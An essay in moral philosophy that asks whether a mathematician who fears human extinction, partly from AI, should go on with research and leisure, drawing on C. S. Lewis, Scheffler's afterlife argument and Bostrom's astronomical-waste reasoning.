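# Existential risk and the case for continuing research and other enjoyable pursuits

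## The dispute and three reasons for stopping

The ethics of existential risk is the branch of moral philosophy about how bad the end of humanity would be and how much people ought to do, or give up, to prevent it. One practical question is whether someone who takes the danger seriously may carry on with work and pleasures that do nothing to reduce it. Suppose a number theorist believes there is a one-in-ten chance of human extinction within the next few decades. She has a secure job, two unfinished papers and a conjecture she has wanted to settle since graduate school, and the question is whether she should go on proving theorems.

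People who answer no often hear that their reasoning amounts to "don't do anything fun because we might die", a paraphrase of a common complaint with no known author. Critics argue that if the danger of extinction were reason enough to give up number theory, it would also be reason enough to give up music and holidays. Hardly anyone would accept that, so they conclude that the case against number theory must contain a mistake.

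### What the mathematician believes

Her estimate is not eccentric. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI, has put the odds of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with AI alone contributing about 1 in 10. *The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reproduces Ord's figures alongside the philosopher William MacAskill's much lower guess of around 1% for extinction this century.

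Nobody has measured these risks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates for AI that run from 99.99% down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who offers such a number is making a wild guess. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, goes further and calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. The number theorist may well be wrong about the odds, but according to the complaint about fun, she does not have to stop even if her estimate of one in ten is right.

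The number theorist fears extinction, but the usual term, *existential risk*, is broader. It means the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have held. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which likewise includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. A collapse from which the survivors never recovered would count. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers use these terms differently, but extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so if the number theorist gives extinction one chance in ten, she must give existential catastrophe at least that. *Risk reduction* is work or spending meant to make such an event less likely.

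In economics, the *opportunity cost* of a year she spends on the conjecture is the value of the best thing she could have done instead. If she could have done useful research into pandemic prevention, the opportunity cost is high. If her only alternative was committee work, it is close to zero. Mathematicians weigh opportunity costs even when catastrophe isn't a consideration. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at Toronto who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that in the last years before the prize he "stopped doing fun side projects" and kept to work with a high return. Each side project would have taken months away from his work on a larger theorem.

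*Marginal value* is the good done by one more hour or pound, given the time and money people already devote to a cause. People easily confuse it with the value of the whole cause. Preventing extinction is enormously valuable, but one more afternoon of a number theorist's time spent on it may not be, because she may lack the training or someone else may already be doing what she would have done.

### The argument for stopping

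Written out in steps, the case against her going on looks like this:

1. There is a substantial chance, say one in ten, that humanity will die out within a few decades.
2. Extinction would be far worse than the loss of any theorem.
3. By giving her hours to risk reduction, the mathematician could make extinction slightly less likely.
4. So much is at stake that even this slight reduction does more good than the same hours of mathematics.
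5. A person ought to use each hour where it does the most good.
6. Therefore she ought to stop proving theorems and give her hours to risk reduction.

The second premise needs only ordinary assumptions. 80,000 Hours multiplies a 3% chance that everyone dies by the 10 billion people likely to be alive in the middle of the century, which gives 300 million expected deaths (deaths weighted by their probability). With the number theorist's figure of one in ten, the same calculation gives a billion. These totals count only people alive at the time, and including the generations who might have followed makes them vastly larger.

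The usual support for the fourth premise is that the possible loss is so great that almost any reduction in its probability is worthwhile. As Greaves sets out the reasoning, anything that lowers the probability "by even a tiny amount" could plausibly have very high expected value, and if so, these risks should plausibly be among our top priorities. This is the core of the *priority argument*, which holds that so much is at stake that risk reduction should come before nearly everything else. The 80,000 Hours guide summarizes it as "our first priority should be to survive."

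The argument relies heavily on the fifth premise, but most writers who worry about extinction don't go that far. The careers guide addresses readers who *want* to have a large positive impact with their careers, so it doesn't cover readers without that aim or what anyone does outside work. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, tries to recruit mathematicians to work on making AI safe and asks which theorems "deserve the effort". Yet Levine also says that a person can prove a theorem for its beauty and then ask what it implies for safety. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion among people who mostly think the danger is grave, one participant declined to say whether they would work on enhancing human intelligence. They explained that answering would make it look as if anyone who tried to solve one problem had to consider every related problem.

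An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) uses stronger language. Its title calls lowering the risk of extinction "an overriding priority" and all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". The essay replied to a survey about how societies might cope with AI, and it does not discuss number theory. But anyone who takes "overriding" literally, and applies it to how each hour is spent, has accepted something very close to premise 5.

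### The proves-too-much objection

The *proves-too-much objection* is that an argument for stopping research because of existential risk would equally forbid every enjoyable activity. It is a reductio ad absurdum, in which one infers that at least one premise is false because the premises lead to a conclusion that nobody can accept.

The argument against proving theorems also rules out a Friday concert. The first two premises describe the world, so they stay the same. The number theorist could have spent those three hours on risk reduction. If a slight fall in the chance of extinction does more good than three hours of number theory, it presumably does more good than a string quartet. She ought to use each hour where it does the most good, so she may not go. The same reasoning rules out dinner with friends afterwards and a Saturday off. The argument extends to these activities because its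 only objection to the theorems was the time they take.

A reductio leaves open which premise to give up, so people on the other side can reply in several ways. They could accept the conclusion and stay at home. They could say that a person who never sees friends soon works badly, so the evening was no real loss to risk reduction. They could also soften the fifth premise so that it says a person ought to use a fair share of her *working* time where it does the most good, and may spend the rest as she likes.

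That last repair permits the concert but not work on the conjecture. The number theorist's Friday evening is her own, but number theory is her job, and the milder premise still applies to jobs. Showing that the argument would rule out dinner refutes the version in the numbered list, but it doesn't settle whether a less demanding version could still give her reason to stop doing number theory.

### Three different reasons

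So far the only charge against mathematics is that it uses up hours. People who want research to stop often have something else in mind, and the phrase "because we might die" covers at least three different reasons:

- (a) The activity takes time and money from risk reduction.
- (b) Its results may come too late to matter, because the people who would have used them may be dead.
- (c) It makes catastrophe more likely.

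The three reasons for stopping are different objections, and a single change can meet some of them without meeting the others. Suppose the number theorist resigns and spends ten years on a beach. If the objection was that her research took time away from reducing risk, it still applies, because she isn't spending that time on risk reduction now either. If it was that her theorems would arrive too late, it doesn't apply to the beach, which she enjoys immediately. And if it was that her results helped somebody build a weapon, resigning ends her contribution, even if she never does anything else useful.

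The reasons for stopping can conflict, as Tsimerman's career shows. He regards AI safety as the most important issue of our time and a machine learning lab as the best place to work on it, according to Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He joined the safety team at OpenAI, and says in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he is trying "to direct people into AI safety as much as I can". The mathematician who started the *Feeling the Doom* discussion mainly wanted to keep colleagues from joining the leading AI companies before they had heard the basic arguments about extinction. Recruiting them to safety research was "much more of a stretch goal". A move from number theory to an AI company can look admirable to someone who, like Tsimerman, asks where time does the most good, but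 alarming to someone who thinks such companies are the source of the danger.

Tsimerman has also stopped taking graduate students. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics "within two years", and fears that a student who starts a conventional project now would be training for a career that may not exist. This differs from the concern that results will come too late, because in that future everyone is alive and the theorem has been proved, though not by the student. Klainerman describes how OpenAI's run of AI-generated proofs in September and October 2026 has deepened this fear among mathematicians. The fear is about jobs and purpose, and would be just as reasonable if the chance of extinction were zero.

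The three reasons apply very unevenly to different activities. Pure mathematics needs its own row because it is only partly like leisure. Yu Deng, another of the 2026 Fields medallists, predicted at the prizewinners' press conference, as described by Understanding AI, that the way people study mathematics will change but that "the joy we get from studying math" will not. In giving joy, mathematics is like a concert, but it also produces knowledge. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematical understanding, contrasts mathematics, whose purpose was knowledge, with chess, which survived the arrival of unbeatable computers because its purpose was pleasure. Knowledge can arrive late, and other people can use it for good or ill.

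| Activity | (a) Takes time and money from risk reduction | (b) Results may come too late | (c) Makes catastrophe more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure (a concert, dinner with friends) | Yes, if the hours would otherwise have gone to risk reduction | No, the enjoyment is immediate | No |
| Pure mathematics | Yes, on the same condition | Partly: understanding comes at once, applications perhaps decades later | Rarely, though some results help to build dangerous technology |
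| Safety research | No, though a weak project can displace a better one | Yes, if the danger arrives first | Sometimes, if it also speeds up the dangerous technology |
| Research that creates a hazard (making a virus spread more easily) | Yes, but this is the lesser worry | Possibly | Yes |

Leisure and pure mathematics both take time that could go toward reducing existential risk, so the objection that the argument proves too much has force when the complaint is about time. Anyone who condemns work on a conjecture because of the lost hours must explain why going to a concert is different. The objection is weaker when the complaint is about danger, because some research is dangerous in a way that leisure is not. A critic who wants to stop a virus experiment because the virus might escape can consistently go out to dinner.

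In the middle column, safety research is the work most exposed to lateness. A safeguard is useless if it is finished a week after the disaster, whereas a theorem about prime numbers loses nothing by appearing in 2070, provided someone is alive to read it. It is also hard to say in advance what would be lost by delaying pure mathematics. *Math after AI* (2026) concludes from history that it is extremely hard to predict which directions will have practical applications.

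Two cells in the last column are open to dispute. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is well intentioned but "speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities". If that is right, some research with "safety" in its name belongs in the bottom row. On mathematics, Levine reminds colleagues that their students become AI engineers and their theorems become those engineers' tools. One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* claims that mathematics has so far mainly made the world's situation worse, by enabling AI to advance with little regard for control. That seems too sweeping for the number theorist's conjecture, which may never be useful to an engineer. Another participant suggests that the idea of making a problem worse may seem foreign to mathematicians because this is hard to do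 in mathematics, except by giving bad advice to others working on the problem.

### How the slogan misleads

Because the complaint about fun mixes these reasons together, it can do harm to either side.

Someone might warn of a one-in-ten chance of disaster and ask a handful of laboratories not to build a particular thing. Retelling that request as "don't do anything fun" makes it sound like mere anxiety and can make worry about extinction look absurd. Warnings that contain no clear request are especially easy to retell this way, because listeners who have not been told what should stop can easily suppose that everything should. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a warning about extinction that drew more than 150 million views within days. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what people are supposed to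 do about it, and that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

The actual demands are much narrower. Klainerman, who does not sympathize with them, foresees a "vocal and moralizing" movement calling for a halt to AI research. Even that halt would not stop number theory or concerts. Levine suggests in a footnote that the safest path may be "don't build it" until there is a sound science of AI, but the same paper invites mathematicians to do more mathematics.

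The slogan can also weaken the defence of research. Suppose a critic tells a virologist that an experiment is too dangerous, and the virologist replies that by this logic nobody could ever go to a concert. That would be a good reply to a complaint about wasted time, but the critic's objection was about danger. The critic can agree about the concert and ask about the virus again, and by then the virologist has missed a chance to defend the experiment and may look evasive.

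The same thing happens with AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who founded a nonprofit to build safer systems, said that a catastrophe such as extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable" (Fortune, 2025). He was talking about a danger that some people may be creating for everyone else, which an evening of chamber music does not do. To answer him, an AI company has to argue that the chance is smaller than 1% or that the benefits justify it, and comparing its work to a concert supports neither argument.

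## Whether a threat of extinction takes the point out of ordinary pursuits

Suppose that nobody asks the number theorist to stop, that she has no skill that would help prevent a catastrophe, and that her theorems endanger no one. Her research then takes nothing away from efforts to reduce the risk. She may still remember the one-in-ten chance of extinction and wonder why she should bother with the conjecture. She suspects that the work itself has lost its point, not that she should spend the afternoon on something else. If the work has lost its point, the Friday concert may have too.

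Students at Oxford had a similar worry in October 1939, a few weeks after Britain declared war on Germany. C. S. Lewis, who taught English literature there, addressed it in a sermon at the university church, *Learning in War-Time* (Lewis, 1939). He asked what use there was in students beginning a task they had so little chance of finishing, and how they could go on caring about "placid occupations" while their friends' lives and the liberties of Europe were at risk.

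### What Lewis told the students

Lewis replied that people had always lived in danger, so the war had not created a new situation. They had always had plausible reasons to put off learning until some danger had passed. If they had postponed the search for knowledge until they were secure, he wrote, "the search would never have begun." Instead they proved theorems in besieged cities and made jokes on the scaffold.

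This history is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that those people were right to behave as they did. Lewis recognized this, saying that human beings are fallen creatures, so something isn't rational just because it is in their nature. His argument does defeat a policy of waiting, since someone who resolves to take up number theory again once the world is safe has in effect resolved to give it up. But a person could still stop for one emergency without being ready to stop for all of them, if she had grounds for thinking this one was different.

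Lewis also doubted that people could give up ordinary pursuits even if they tried. He had expected life in the trenches of the First World War to be all war, but found that the nearer he got to the front line, the less anyone talked about the campaign. He thought people who give up good culture end up with a worse kind: "if you don't read good books you will read bad ones." This psychological claim doesn't depend on theology, and it applies to extinction as readily as to Hitler. A number theorist who gives up her subject for the sake of humanity may well spend her evenings scrolling through alarming posts. But the claim supports less than Lewis wanted. It gives her a reason to keep some intellectual life, which could be an hour with a good book at night, but doesn't settle what she should do for work.

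His next argument compares war service to rescuing a drowning man, which he calls "a duty worth dying for, but not worth living for." A person may have a duty to attempt the rescue even if it kills him, and someone who lives on a dangerous coast perhaps ought to learn life-saving in advance. But a person who thought and talked of nothing else, and demanded that all other activities stop until everyone could swim, would be a monomaniac.

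Lewis's reason for this is religious. He holds that war is a finite object, that nothing finite is fit to hold a human soul's whole attention, and that anyone who surrenders himself entirely to a nation or a party gives Caesar what belongs to God. A reader without that belief can keep the comparison but needs another basis for it, such as a limit on what morality can demand of one person. The comparison also weakens as the stakes rise. In Lewis's example, people drown one at a time and the village outlives them. If a single wave could destroy the whole village, the villagers would have reason to spend much more of their time working on the sea wall, although it still wouldn't follow that they should give up all other pursuits.

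Lewis told students who feared they would not have time to finish that nobody does. Even the longest life leaves a scholar in any field a beginner, so he advised them to hold long-term plans lightly and work from moment to moment. This is good advice for someone who fears an early death, but it helps less with extinction. A scholar who dies with her work unfinished can ordinarily leave it to somebody, but not if humanity dies out. Lewis himself relied on there being successors when he told the students not to trouble much over the ultimate significance of what they dug up, since finding that significance might fall to "men who come after".

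Lewis made a similar omission when he turned to the fear of death. He said that war brings some deaths forward but does not make death more frequent, because "100 per cent of us die, and the percentage cannot be increased." Harris, the chaplain of the University of Edinburgh, notes in the commentary *Learning in Wartime* that Lewis does not mention maiming, starvation, rape or torture. His percentage also counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would leave it at 100 but would also prevent every later birth. Most people who fear extinction think that preventing those births adds a great deal to the harm, though it may add little if, as some philosophers think, people who never come into existence lose nothing.

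Other parts of the sermon depend on Christian belief. Lewis argued that a Christian student had always faced a graver question than the war, which was how to justify spending time on mathematics or biology while moving every moment towards heaven or hell. If learning could be justified despite that, he reasoned, it could be justified in any circumstances. He answered that God creates no appetite in vain, and that study humbly offered to God can lead to him. An unbeliever can't take comfort from this, since she doesn't share the beliefs behind the question or the answer.

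Lewis still thought that taking part in the war was a duty. He told the students only that if their country let them remain at Oxford, this was some evidence that study was their present calling. Harris recounts that Lewis offered to instruct cadets and, when the authorities declined, joined the Home Guard, a volunteer defence force. Many scholars moved entirely to war work. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, reported to the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park the day after Britain declared war. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin spent much of the war in military intelligence.

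These people could leave their subjects for war work and still believe in them. Turing could do something for the war that very few others could, which was a strong reason to go however much he valued logic. Austin went back to philosophy when the war ended. A student whom Harris describes, who left Edinburgh in February 2022 to fight for Ukraine, comes closer to the number theorist's worry. The student felt that the country's defence had to come first and also that working for a degree had lost its relevance, but a person can think the first without thinking the second.

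### The sinking ship

After Hiroshima, Lewis (1948) took up a harder version of the question in *On Living in an Atomic Age*. He told readers to live as they would have lived when plague visited London almost every year, or as they already lived in an age of cancer and motor accidents. If the bomb came, they should be "doing sensible and human things", such as praying, teaching, and playing tennis or darts. In March 2026, Merzbacher's *What remains for us?* applied this list to a different fear, the machine-learning researcher's own sense that there was little point in learning or making things that AI could produce as well. Merzbacher answered that some activities are worth doing for the process, just as a player wants to play the game and would be disappointed to be handed the win.

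Lewis then considered the obvious objection that, although death is nothing new, the bomb might destroy civilization for good. He answered that civilization was always going to end, because the suns will run down and organic life cannot last. He called nature "a sinking ship". He conceded that passengers on such a ship would still care if they heard that the boiler might blow up now, but he thought those who knew the ship was sinking would be less frantic than those who had imagined it might arrive somewhere.

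That concession is a large one. A commenter on an online copy of Lewis's essay objected that being wiped out thousands or millions of times sooner than necessary matters considerably. If the ship will stay afloat for another million years, its passengers can raise families on it and have good reason to repair the boiler.

The comparison with plague is also weak because plague and Viking raids were long-standing dangers that an ordinary Londoner could do little about, and they did not threaten the species. A risk as high as the number theorist's cannot be long-standing. A species that ran Toby Ord's 1-in-6 risk every century would have about one chance in 9,000 of lasting fifty centuries, and human beings have lasted roughly three thousand centuries. If Ord's estimate is anywhere near right, something recent has raised the danger, and people may be able to undo what they have recently done.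 Lewis's advice to stop whimpering is still sound for someone who can do nothing, but it gives no reason to neglect a danger that somebody can reduce.

The person who posted that copy of the essay recommended its opening paragraphs to people worried about AI but rejected its later supernaturalism. Lewis thought the two belonged together. He argued that if nature is all there is, nobody who keeps this in mind can go on taking serious pleasure in music, because its apparent significance is an illusion. He thought defying the universe and living by human values anyway was far better than grabbing what pleasures one can, but still incoherent, because those values would be accidents of the same meaningless process. On this view, an unbeliever's pursuits would be undermined even without the threat of the bomb.

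A secular reader has good reason to reject that step, because it assumes that a feeling with a physical cause can't be a response to anything of real value. Someone who knows that her response to music has a physical cause can still be right that one quartet is better than another. But a reader who rejects the step can't rely on Lewis's account of why tennis and darts are worth the time, and has to supply another.

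Lewis is more convincing near the end of the essay, where he says that people should never put survival first, even the survival of the species, and that it is worth having only if they can get it by honourable and merciful means. He presents this as spiritual law, but many unbelievers agree that some acts are wrong even if they would save humanity. This is a reason not to call risk reduction an "overriding" priority, as the essay for Imagining the Digital Future did, if that means any method is allowed, but it is not an objection to working hard on risk reduction by decent means.

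### Thirty days after the funeral

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) examines how much of what people value depends on there being later generations, without appealing to God. He uses "afterlife" in an unusual sense, to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He gave the lectures at Berkeley and later published them, with replies from four other philosophers, as *Death and the Afterlife*.

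Scheffler begins with a thought experiment in which you will live out a normal life span, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would say the asteroid didn't matter to them just because it wouldn't shorten their lives, which suggests that people care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would weigh the end of torture against the end of joy to decide whether the news was good or bad. He expects that they would be dismayed, and that much of what they now do would come to seem less worth doing.

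Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time. Scheffler thinks that either feature is enough to make a project vulnerable, and much of science, medicine and political reform has at least one of them. His point is not just that people don't pursue goals they cannot reach, since researchers cheerfully pursue goals that they don't expect anyone to reach until they are dead. The prospect of everyone else dying would discourage them, even though the prospect of their own deaths doesn't. If he is right, Lewis gave only half of the explanation of why scholars can live with unfinished work. The other half is that they expect someone else to continue it.

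The asteroid would also kill the friends and children who outlived you, and horror at that might overwhelm any other reaction. So Scheffler adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early in this case, but there are no successors, the people whom Lewis's percentage left out. James imagines an apathetic world where people lose interest even in sex, and where the narrator rarely takes pleasure in books, music and wine and finds that pleasure hard to tell from pain. Scheffler doubts that the last generation would simply be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after it, because he finds it incredible that a supply of caregiving robots would restore people's calm. He allows that all this is speculation and that a novelist has no special authority about it.

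His expectations for different pursuits come to roughly this:

| Pursuit | How it fares without later generations | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research, earthquake safety | Loses most of its point | The benefits come late and would have gone mostly to people who will never exist |
| Keeping up a tradition or a community | Loses most of its point | The aim is that it should last |
| Art and scholarship | Unclear | The people who do it usually have an audience in mind, and the audience will soon be gone |
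| Food, wine, sex, the enjoyment of nature | Perhaps duller | The reward is immediate, but may depend on seeing one's life as part of a longer human history |
| Friendship | Stays important, perhaps more so | Friends give comfort, though friendships also feed on outside interests that may fade |
| Games | May survive | Nothing outside the game was at stake |
| Relief from severe pain | Unaffected | Pain is as bad as ever |

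Scheffler calls games "self-contained bubbles of significance". A player who wants a hotel on her Monopoly square knows that it matters only within the game, so the news that humanity will end doesn't make it matter less. He is less sure that people would go on playing. Games appeal partly because they offer relief from things that really matter, and people who felt that little mattered might have nothing to seek relief from.

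Number theory belongs in the row marked "unclear". Scheffler distinguishes the claim that people would lose confidence in their pursuits from the claim that the pursuits would really be worth less, and he argues directly only for the first. To connect the two, he imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe there will be future generations. Nobody would think that taking it made cancer research worthwhile again, so people must think the value of such work depends on whether there will in fact be later generations, though they may be wrong. For intellectual work, Scheffler is drawn to two answers. It might be just as valuable as before, in which case scholars would be mistaken to lose heart. Or a historian who lost faith in a study of Bulgarian military history might have discovered that its value had always depended on its place in a continuing human story.

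### Whether people should despair

Susan Wolf's reply in *Death and the Afterlife* focuses more on how people ought to react to news of humanity's coming extinction than on how they would. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf accepts that the news would be unsettling at first but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

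Wolf and Scheffler disagree over Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is billions of years away, and that Alvy might have a point if it were due soon after his own lifetime. Wolf thinks that eighty years or so would still give him ample time, and reason, to do something useful with his education. Scheffler isn't sure that people have a reason to be calm about a distant end. He suspects that they simply cannot take in a figure like a billion years. This suspicion supports Wolf's view, because if people are calm only because they can't picture the distant end, their calm doesn't show what makes their work worthwhile, and their despair about a nearer end may not show it either.

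If value strictly depended on later generations, nothing would have value, because humanity will eventually end. If a generation's pursuits matter only when another generation with worthwhile pursuits follows, the last generation's pursuits don't matter, so neither do those of the generation before, and so on back to the present. The *Death and the Afterlife* review in Boston Review compares such a future to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation's value depends on the next. Scheffler claims only that many pursuits would lose their point, and he lists exceptions. But for anything to matter, some things must be worth doing whether or not anyone follows, and the question for the number theorist is whether proving theorems is one of them.

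Harry Frankfurt, who also replied to Scheffler, argued that whatever people value for its own sake keeps its value, and that a painter could find a marvellous painting enormously satisfying even if nobody would be left to admire it after the thirty days. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler answers that valuing a thing is different from being moved to make more of it. Altshuler imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death and before anyone finds it. Altshuler suspects that most people in that position would not write the reply to Scheffler.

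The island example removes living readers as well as future ones, and Altshuler concedes that Frankfurt could object to this. Timmerman's example in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* keeps the living audience. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value the sculpture less, because the same people will see it and enjoy it just as much as she had expected. He allows that reasonable people's intuitions differ.

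This is convincing in Alice's case because she never counted on future generations. A mathematician usually hopes that others will build on her theorem, and without them it would lose that part of its value. It would still be valuable for what she comes to understand and can explain to living colleagues.

Timmerman thinks most people are more like Alice than the cancer researcher, because their careers and hobbies are mainly meant to affect people who already exist. Those who do lose a project might find another that is just as good. He imagines a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they go. They fill the week with bicycle tours and Versailles and have a better holiday than the one they had planned. They are still right to be sorry about the Louvre, and he thinks people could likewise be right to lament the end of humanity even if their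 own lives went no worse. A few projects might even become more pressing. Altshuler gives the example of protecting the African rhino from human beings, a job that would have a definite end in an infertile world.

These cases all stipulate that extinction is certain, but the number theorist thinks humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next few decades. If she is right, even work that would be worthless without successors may well have them. The chance that it won't is a reason to value the work less, but not to treat it as worthless. She may also be able to help reduce the risk, whereas Scheffler's characters have no way of stopping the asteroid or curing the infertility.

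### From valuing art to preventing extinction

Scheffler concludes that if much of what people care about would lose its point without successors, then the living depend on future generations too, and have reasons of their own to work on problems such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. People usually think of future generations as dependent on them, and of protecting those generations as a burdensome duty.

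It is less clear how far ahead these reasons reach. The Boston Review critic observes that if only an imminent end would dishearten people, each of them needs humanity to last just a few generations after their own death, and someone thinking only of herself could accept a catastrophe after that. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues instead that humanity's end matters to people because they are attached to its future, whether or not they contribute to it. This seems to fit the number theorist, who might be very sorry to think that nobody in 2300 will know what a prime number is, even if her theorem would never do anything for the welfare of people living then.

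A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's state of mind. Extinction would destroy all existing art, or at least everyone who could experience it, and would prevent any more from being made. So anyone who believes that art is good in itself has a reason to prevent extinction. The same reasoning applies to friendship, justice, knowledge and many other things, including mathematics. Because the argument starts from the premise that mathematics is worth having, it gives the number theorist no reason to value her own work less.

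The conclusion is only that she has *a* reason to prevent extinction. To show that this is the most important thing she could do for mathematics, someone would have to add that extinction is fairly likely to happen fairly soon, and that people can do something about it. Even then, the argument would not apply to someone convinced that nothing can be done, or to someone who thinks that duties to family and neighbours outweigh duties to any number of distant strangers.

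The most interesting exemption relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. People promote a value when they try to increase the amount of it in the world, and honour it when they live up to it in their own conduct. A person who wants to promote mathematics might leave the subject, make a fortune in finance and pay ten other people to prove theorems. She might also leave to work on preventing extinction, for the same reason. A person who honours mathematics proves her own theorems carefully and teaches them honestly, and doesn't think she has failed the subject because there could have been more of it. Lewis takes this view of mercy and honour when he refuses to put even the survival of the species first.

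So a number theorist who honours mathematics can agree that extinction would end mathematics and still go back to working on a conjecture. This doesn't excuse her from every duty to reduce the risk, since she may think she owes other people some help in staying alive. But she would owe them that help even if none of them cared about mathematics.

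## From the size of the future to the priority of reducing risk

How much the number theorist owes other people depends partly on how much good she could do for them. The fourth premise of the argument for stopping was that, with so much at stake, even slightly reducing the chance of extinction does more good than spending the same hours on mathematics. This is far from obvious if only the people alive at the time count. A one-in-ten chance of extinction means about a billion expected deaths, so if her whole career reduced that chance by a billionth of its size, she would save about one life in expectation. Writers who put risk reduction before nearly everything else reach much larger totals because they also count everyone who could live later.

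### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by arguing that each year humanity delays spreading into space, it loses possible worthwhile lives, because stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilization could use to support them. To estimate the loss, he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars, each able to support ten billion people. That makes 10²³ people at a time, and a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second, since he estimated that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain needs only about 10¹⁷.

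Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures look like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can speed up or delay space settlement only by years or decades. One extra percentage point on the chance of having a billion years is worth ten million years, so by his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one point would justify a delay of over ten million years. He told utilitarians, who think people should maximize total well-being, that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four." According to a reference entry called *astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase in his title differently, to mean the loss if humanity never spreads into space at all.

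In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom tried to show that the argument works even without space travel. Thorstad sets out the calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) before criticizing it. Suppose humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, with a population of one billion. That is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

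With space settlement and simulated minds, the total rises to 10⁵² lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) quotes Bostrom's claim that, even if this number has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually multiply to a figure ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't change his conclusion because even the smaller figure is enormous.

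Bostrom condensed the lesson into a rule of thumb he called *maxipok*: anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) quote the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* before arguing against it. The rule applies only to someone pursuing the impartial good, which means trying to do what is best with everyone's interests counted equally. The number theorist isn't trying to do that at a Friday concert. She can use maxipok to choose among good causes, but not to decide how much of her life to give to them.

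The multiplication also assumes that it is a loss when possible people never exist, and that this loss adds up person by person. On a *person-affecting view*, an act is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, usually those who already exist. Bostrom wrote that, on this view, extinction would be bad because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss in the same range as those from world poverty and disease. Reducing the risk would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. He added that some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy. They would then have a huge personal stake both in avoiding catastrophe and in reaching that future quickly, and would have to balance safety against speed.

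Other views count future people without adding up their welfare. Average utilitarians care about how well off people are on average, but they too can have reason to want a vast future. Tarsney and Thomas show that averaging comes to behave like adding when there is a large enough population that the choice can't affect. That population includes past people, animals and possibly aliens. When it is large enough, each extra happy person moves the average by nearly the same tiny amount, so a trillion of them move it about a trillion times as much. Without this background population, average utilitarians would rather double the welfare of ten billion existing people than create any number of new people who are only 50% better off than those people are now.

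### From what is best to what one ought to do

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends the stronger claim that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The "far future" here means everything from roughly a hundred years ahead.

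To test the claim they compare spending on catastrophes with antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of how many people are still to come. The smallest allows ten billion lives a century for ten thousand centuries and excludes both space settlement and digital minds. Their estimates of the lives that $100 would save, or the equivalent, are these:

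| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

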